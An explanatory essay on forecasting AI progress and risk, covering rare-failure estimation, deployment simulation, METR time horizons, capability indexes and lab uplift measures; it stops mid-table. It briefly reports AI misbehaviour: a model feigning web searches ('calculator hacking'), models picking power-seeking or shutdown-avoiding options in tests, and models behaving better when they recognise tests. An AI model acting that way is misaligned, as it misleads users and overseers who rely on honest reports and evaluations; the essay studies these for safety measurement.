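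Training after pretraining can also make a model's performance harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions, reinforcement learning from human feedback had made no difference to the average score, so pretraining was a sufficient guide to that score. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), training after pretraining often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can differ widely.

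A curve based on pretraining compute alone may therefore predict loss almost perfectly and still miss the finished model's score by a wide margin. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict the gain that stronger models would get on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning. But that gain came from changing the prompt, without further training, so their result is only indirect evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning are predictable.

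### Forecasting rare failures

Average scores do little to predict failures that are rare but serious. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about one time in 20. In a deployment with a billion prompts, that rate would mean three million failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer. A model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may occasionally get a harmful answer. Even if every answer in a test is harmless, some prompts will have had a higher chance of producing harm than others, and the highest probabilities show how fast the danger grows as more people try to get harmful answers.

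The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For a common type of distribution, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n once n is large. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which makes the curve a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

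For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million, or 10^−6, and Q(1,000) is one in ten thousand, or 10^−4. Using ten times as many prompts reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst of the first 1,000.

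Risk can also build up across many prompts that are each low-risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Absolute errors averaged under 2 percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small, but the method is meant to forecast small probabilities,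 so the relative errors matter more.

The new method still did better than the simpler approach of fitting a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. In a separate test with 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, the method also forecast fairly accurately how likely the model was to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. That test used multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a real task.

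Most of the tests on dangerous substances measured the chance that a model would write one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. But real users could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller trial that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

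The method has limits that more careful fitting would not remove. Jones and colleagues never forecast results for more than a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, while popular models receive billions a day. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts as they learn what works, so the worst prompt after release may be unlike anything in the test.

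Another problem is that measuring a one-in-a-million probability by brute force takes millions of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how importance sampling can lower that number. Researchers steer a model to produce harmful answers more often, then reduce each answer's weight according to how much the steering raised its probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour remains difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat collecting real examples by brute force and training a model to imitate them.

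A lab can forecast more common failures by replaying old conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. An automated grader measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the researchers used these rates as forecasts. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

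When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The simulation's replayed conversations also look more natural to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A detector based on GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests but flagged only about 5% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

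The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better overall. It was better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, so it is most useful when there are large changes to predict. Williams and colleagues finalised these forecasts before seeing the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release.

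Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could fix much of the problem, at least for chatbots. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

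Outsiders can use the method too. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

This approach will usually miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Automated red teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model fail, can find such failures, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards might help measure rare failures. It wouldn't help if a new model has a tool that earlier models lacked, because old conversations don't show how people would use it.

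## Extrapolating trends in measured capability

A scaling law can predict the performance of a model that a lab is about to train, but a forecast for 2028 concerns models that nobody has designed yet. For these, forecasters usually plot past models' scores against their release dates and extend the trend.

AI systems saturate most benchmarks too soon for the scores to show a useful trend. In CORE-Bench, for example, AI systems must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, they went from a success rate of about 20% to saturating the test in fifteen months. Researchers then move on to a harder test, and a score of 40% on the new one has no obvious relation to 90% on the old one. METR avoids this problem by grading every task by how long it takes a person. A capabilities index instead estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores themselves.

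### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) If nobody has a successful time for a task, a METR researcher estimates its length. Task lengths range from one second to more than 20 hours.

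An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look through suspicious passes for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each model. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be rearranged as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
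- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family dominates the fit.

For Claude Opus 4.6, h was just under 12 hours and β was about 0.6. The curve therefore gives the model an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. METR finds the 80% horizon by setting p = 0.8 in the same formula, which gives h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes.

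The horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. People often mistake it for the time an AI system can work unattended, and Anthropic's essay encourages this by describing Claude Mythos Preview as able to "work for" at least 16 hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

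### From horizons to a trend

The last step is to plot the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Each doubling takes up the same height on this scale, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) was METR's first estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is growing. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In 2019, GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take them about 50 minutes. That is 10.6 doublings in six years, or one every seven months or just under.

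Version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time now depends much more on where the trend starts. Since 2019 it is still 196 days, although the earliest models keep their old scores because METR did not retest them. For models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. Part of the change came from old models doing worse on the new tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper.

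The choice of doubling time changes the forecast for when AI will be able to complete a month of human work, about 167 hours. Reaching that level from 12 hours in February 2026 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. At the recent rate of about four months per doubling, this would take 15 months, until May 2027. It would take 27 months, until spring 2028, at the original rate of seven months. METR's own figures for different starting years are even further apart.

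| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 11 months |

A long window includes years when labs built models quite differently, while a short one contains few models and may reflect a temporary burst. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning has driven the burst, which will fade once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of labs' computing budgets. If so, the 89-day figure is accurate for 2024 and 2025 but a poor guide to 2027.

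Ajeya Cotra had to make this choice just before the data changed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40. Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated 12 hours in February. The AI Futures Project also moved towards the faster rate. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland to 4.5. They cited both the new models and version 1.1.

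Choosing individual models distorts a trend more than choosing a time window does. The three time horizons in Anthropic's essay imply a doubling time of 2.7 months between Claude Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 and four months between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, an apparent slowdown. Opus 3 was a poor starting point, though, because GPT-4 had reached the same horizon of about four minutes a year earlier. METR's January estimate for Sonnet 3.7 was 60 minutes, not the hour and a half in Anthropic's essay, and using METR's figure almost eliminates the apparent slowdown.

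### How far the estimates can move

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, where forecasters need them most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three. Because of these errors, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

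Even strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures also distort the curve. Under the formula they are almost impossible, so fitting them flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. METR checked the effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon was three hours shorter. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

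| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The private-task figure is lower mainly because it leaves out five public machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. A handful of tasks can thus move the result by 40%, though all of these figures lie within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

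The slope of the trend is more reliable. If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting the times would shrink every model's horizon by that factor, which would lower the line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with several treatments of the human times, including failed attempts. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%.

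An error in the starting level therefore matters less than the choice of window for fitting the trend. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the forecast date for the month-long task by about five months at the fast rate. Using the slow rate instead of the fast one delays it by almost a year.

The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easy tasks, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

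The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) lets the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape, instead of assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

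Models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks. But the tasks can't explain all of it. OpenAI's o1 was already past that stretch in December 2024, at about 40 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours fourteen months later, which is still a doubling every 3.4 months.

### Reliability, tidy tasks and real work

A system that fails half the time is of limited use if someone has to check everything it does. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a work-month. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, it would reach a work-month in mid-2028 at the fast rate and spring 2030 at the slow rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar gap between its horizons, with 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was no better than those of older models, according to The Decoder's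 *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over time, and the flattened curve probably makes the 80% figures too low. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which many employers would care about more. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

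The tasks are also unlike most jobs because they are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a program can mark the answer. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR scored its original tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that none of the tasks involves working with or against anyone else, and that very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

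METR accepts most of this description. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. METR also advises readers to treat a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker. Its defence is that agents improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

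METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data were often weaker than for software. This partly answers Witkin by making the doubling time more believable, but anyone forecasting progress on a particular job still needs to know how far behind that job starts.

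Another critic, Shashwat Goel, argues in *How to game the METR plot* that a lab could raise its models' measured horizons by training on problems similar to METR's, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range where METR then had only 14 tasks, and that the topic of each was public. For most models, METR's results on public and private tasks agree within 5% to 10%. This suggests that leaked answers aren't inflating the scores much, but it doesn't rule out training on the same topics.

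The best way to settle how well the trend carries over to real work is to measure success rates on real tasks of different lengths. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these figures for the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the time horizon for real work is far shorter than METR's chart implies and that, at 80% success, it has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected.

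Naam is clearly right about the level. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's percentages, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Mythos Preview had already passed 16 hours on METR's tasks by then. Naam's claim about speed is less clear, because the horizon in OpenAI's data doubled every five months, which is between METR's fast and slow rates.

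The same calculation for 80% success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, and this near lack of growth fits Naam's complaint. The 80% figures are little more than guesses, because each curve has only two points, both at two hours or more. Still, they show how agents could become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

### After the tasks ran out

METR anticipated that models would reach the limit of what its tasks could measure. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new task set as "now nearly saturated" a month after its release. Mythos Preview then scored "at least" 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

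Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing three people on a single 160-hour task would take about three months of professional work and add only one point to the curve. METR has therefore also tried other measures.

In July 2026 METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the expert with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster.

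This measure has no pass mark to saturate, and it includes the cost of experiments, which time horizons leave out. But it covers a single project that volunteers had already improved 82 times, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. Too few models have been tested so far to show a trend that could be extrapolated.

METR returned to time horizons on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment of public models. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR had to estimate some of the human completion times. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments,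 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasters now have at least two trends to extend, one for tasks a program can check and one for tasks it can't. They have hardly any past data for the second. There is good reason to expect the trends to differ, because labs can use reinforcement learning most easily where they can check answers automatically.

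### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index needs no human times. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, and Anthropic's, the AECI, use item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who sat different papers. The basic formula gives a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
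- a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose a is 1 throughout and model X has a capability of 0. X scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, which puts their difficulties at −1 and 1. A newer model, Y, scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability must be 2, and it should score about 95% on the easy one. Y also scores 27% on a very hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. If model Z has taken only the very hard benchmark and scores 73%, its capability is 4. X and Z can be compared, even though they have never taken the same test, because Y has taken a test in common with each.

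This chain lets an index continue after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that someone keeps adding harder ones before the old ones stop being informative. Scores near the maximum link benchmarks less reliably. In the formula, a rise from 98% to 99% counts more than 17 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a few errors in the answer key can distort the result.

The index also reduces many abilities to one number. Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, which suggests that this is reasonable. But a lab could make great progress in one field with little effect on its index score.

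The units are arbitrary, because multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every a by ten leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 100 to every C and D. Whoever builds an index chooses a convenient scale, for example by giving one reference model 130 points and another 150. A gain of ten points is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other gains on the same index. An AECI score isn't directly comparable with an ECI score, because Anthropic includes internal benchmarks that outsiders don't have.

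Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the deeper objection that no measure of AI has a unit like the degree on a thermometer, which always represents the same amount of extra heat. Equal steps on an index may therefore be unequal steps in capability. The logistic curve in the formula is a convenient assumption, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while fitting the scores about as well.

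This limits what a trend in the index can show. The ratio of two growth rates stays the same if the units change, because both rates are multiplied by the same number, but it can change if the top of the scale is stretched. If each point above 150 represented half as much capability as a point below it, an apparent doubling of the pace at 150 would be no change in the real pace. Time horizons have more meaningful units, but Fithian's result shows they have a milder form of the same problem.

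### Detecting a change of pace

To test whether progress has sped up, analysts fit a line with a bend in it:

C = c + b₁t + b₂ × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date, t₀ is the date of the bend and c is a constant. The index rises by b₁ points a year before the bend and by b₁ + b₂ points a year after it. The acceleration is the second rate divided by the first. If the points are scattered enough that b₂ could easily be zero, the data don't show a change.

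The estimated speedup depends heavily on t₀, the date of the bend. Anthropic tried several dates when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times. With the bend at Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. Mythos Preview was almost the only model after the later bend, so one strong model set the new rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line.

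A one-time jump in scores can easily be mistaken for faster progress. If a model released three months after the bend scores six points above the earlier trend, the formula counts the jump as 24 extra points a year. If progress then returns to its old pace, the estimate falls as later models are added. Analysts should choose the date of the bend before they look at the scores, or at least show the results for every plausible date, because those who search for the most dramatic bend will usually find one.

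The choice of models matters for the same reason. Mowshowitz notes that the case for a lasting change of pace, which METR put at about 1.9 times, depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

The earlier rate matters just as much, because analysts calculate acceleration by dividing the recent rate by it. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the normal rate were a fifth higher than the one METR used, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

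## Estimating from a lab's own records how much AI speeds up its research

A bend in a capabilities index can show that a lab's progress has sped up, but not whether AI is the reason. To find that out, labs have begun to study records of how their own staff work. They use these records to estimate two quantities, neither of which is the same as the lab's acceleration:

- Code output is the amount of code each engineer adds to the company's codebase, compared with an earlier period.
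- Uplift is the factor by which a person's output rises because of AI help.

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that code output had risen to 8 times its earlier level. Its research staff estimated an uplift of about 4x, and the company said that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. These figures differ partly because writing code is only part of research, and partly because a lab's progress depends on computing power as well as staff.

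### Code merged per engineer

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 through 2024. According to a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, output per person then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Anthropic's essay attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average, so a few very heavy users of AI could account for much of it. Use is uneven at OpenAI. In October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, as OpenAI reported in November.

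The average also depends on whom the company counts. Anthropic divides its code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past twelve months, so the average falls if salespeople start adding a few lines each and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that this has distorted the figure much, though his colleague Nate Rush is less sure.

A more serious problem is that lines of code measure only quantity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same.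 But Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of ordinary engineering.

### Asking the staff

A lab can survey its staff directly about useful output. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked research staff about their output on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower than the median answer of about 4, because many respondents may not have considered the biases in such estimates.

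*wunan's shortform* reports that an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users had a median of 2 and a mean above 3. We can't calculate a growth rate from the two medians, because one survey covered heavy users and the other covered research teams more widely. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey's results were little evidence about the overall risk.

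METR had reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which open-source developers worked through real issues in their projects, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose for themselves might use AI mainly on easy tasks, which would exaggerate the speedup. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower.

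The developers in the trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their median estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. This correction is only illustrative, because the trial used much weaker models and part of the error came from the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them, but it isn't evidence that AI was slowing anyone down in 2026.

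Kwa reports that METR could not feasibly repeat the randomized trial with better models because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. Selection would make any trial that went ahead understate the benefit, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse to take part, or to withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an uplift of around 2.

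OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, then having agents is like having 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many people.

That is far below Anthropic's 4, but the questions differ. Having 1.7 times as many people is usually worth less than having everyone work 1.7 times as fast, because larger teams need more coordination, so the equivalent speedup would probably be below 1.7. On the other hand, respondents might have assumed that they would keep older agents if they lost the frontier ones, in which case their answers leave out part of AI's value. A clear advantage of asking about a trade is that respondents must weigh AI against something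 they know to be valuable and don't have to imagine how long their work would have taken without it.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

Faster coding helps little if a researcher is pursuing the wrong idea, so Anthropic tested whether its models could choose what to do next. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Each model proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, with access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

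Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

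The control set makes it possible to estimate what the test implies about ordinary research. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20% of the time otherwise, detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of all decisions for it to do better than the researcher overall (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% is about 50%). Good researchers presumably take detours less often than that.

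The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score, but with 129 moments, chance could move each score by about 8 points in either direction. The improvement is somewhat more certain than those margins suggest, because the models were compared on the same moments. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, though the 20% result shows that it doesn't simply prefer whatever a Claude model proposes. No formula converts these percentages into uplift, but they can give an early sign of whether judgement, which people still mostly supply, will keep limiting the pace of research.

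### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. The index rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

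Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives a starting figure of 1% in March, so almost all of the rise took place within about five months.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. A consistent bias would affect the level of the ratings more than their trend, but the trend could also mislead if staff documented their work differently as they handed more of it to agents.

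When Claude "leads" a task at AL4, a person still decides what to investigate and writes the prompt. The same 26% share can also correspond to different gains in speed, including none. If a lab has 100 equal tasks and AI takes over 26 of them completely, people have 74 left and could get through the list about 1.35 times as fast. If people still do all 100 and AI leads 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, AI again leads 26% of the work (35 out of 135), but the original work goes no faster.

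A reader of Redwood Research's blog made the general objection that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't reflect how AI changes what work a company does. A lab could address this by fixing a list of necessary tasks in advance and tracking how many of them AI leads. METR's investigation in autumn 2026 also suggests that the 26% may not be the source of Anthropic's speed. According to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR heard at Anthropic that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, rather than because it worked fully on its own.

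Agent counts and running times are even less direct measures of progress. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. OpenAI reports that total agent running time was below total human working time until June 2026, but that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. These figures measure how much AI labour goes in, so an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to them as one that succeeds.

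### From code output to uplift

Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code would imply for a researcher's whole output. He used a production function, a formula that economists use to describe how inputs combine. The simplest common one, called Cobb-Douglas, is:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

- Y is the researcher's total output.
- N is the amount of code, and O is the amount of everything else, such as plans, analysis and writing.
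- β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI.

If N rises by a factor of M while O stays the same, the ratio of new output to old is M^β, because the other terms cancel. This ratio is the uplift, U. If M = 8 and β = 0.5, for example, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If coding had taken a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be 2, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

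The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily code can replace other work, is 1. This assumption matters much less. If σ is below 1, code and other work are complements, so extra code is of little use without extra thinking. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of reasoning about which one to try.

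If coding and other research work are complements, researchers should spend less time on coding as it gets faster. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding far more productive, which would leave much more time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers should spend most of their time on coding, and a much smaller gain per hour would explain the same rise. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases, because either coding has become much faster and extra code is worth little, or coding has become moderately faster and extra code is worth a lot.

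| Code and other work are | σ | Code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
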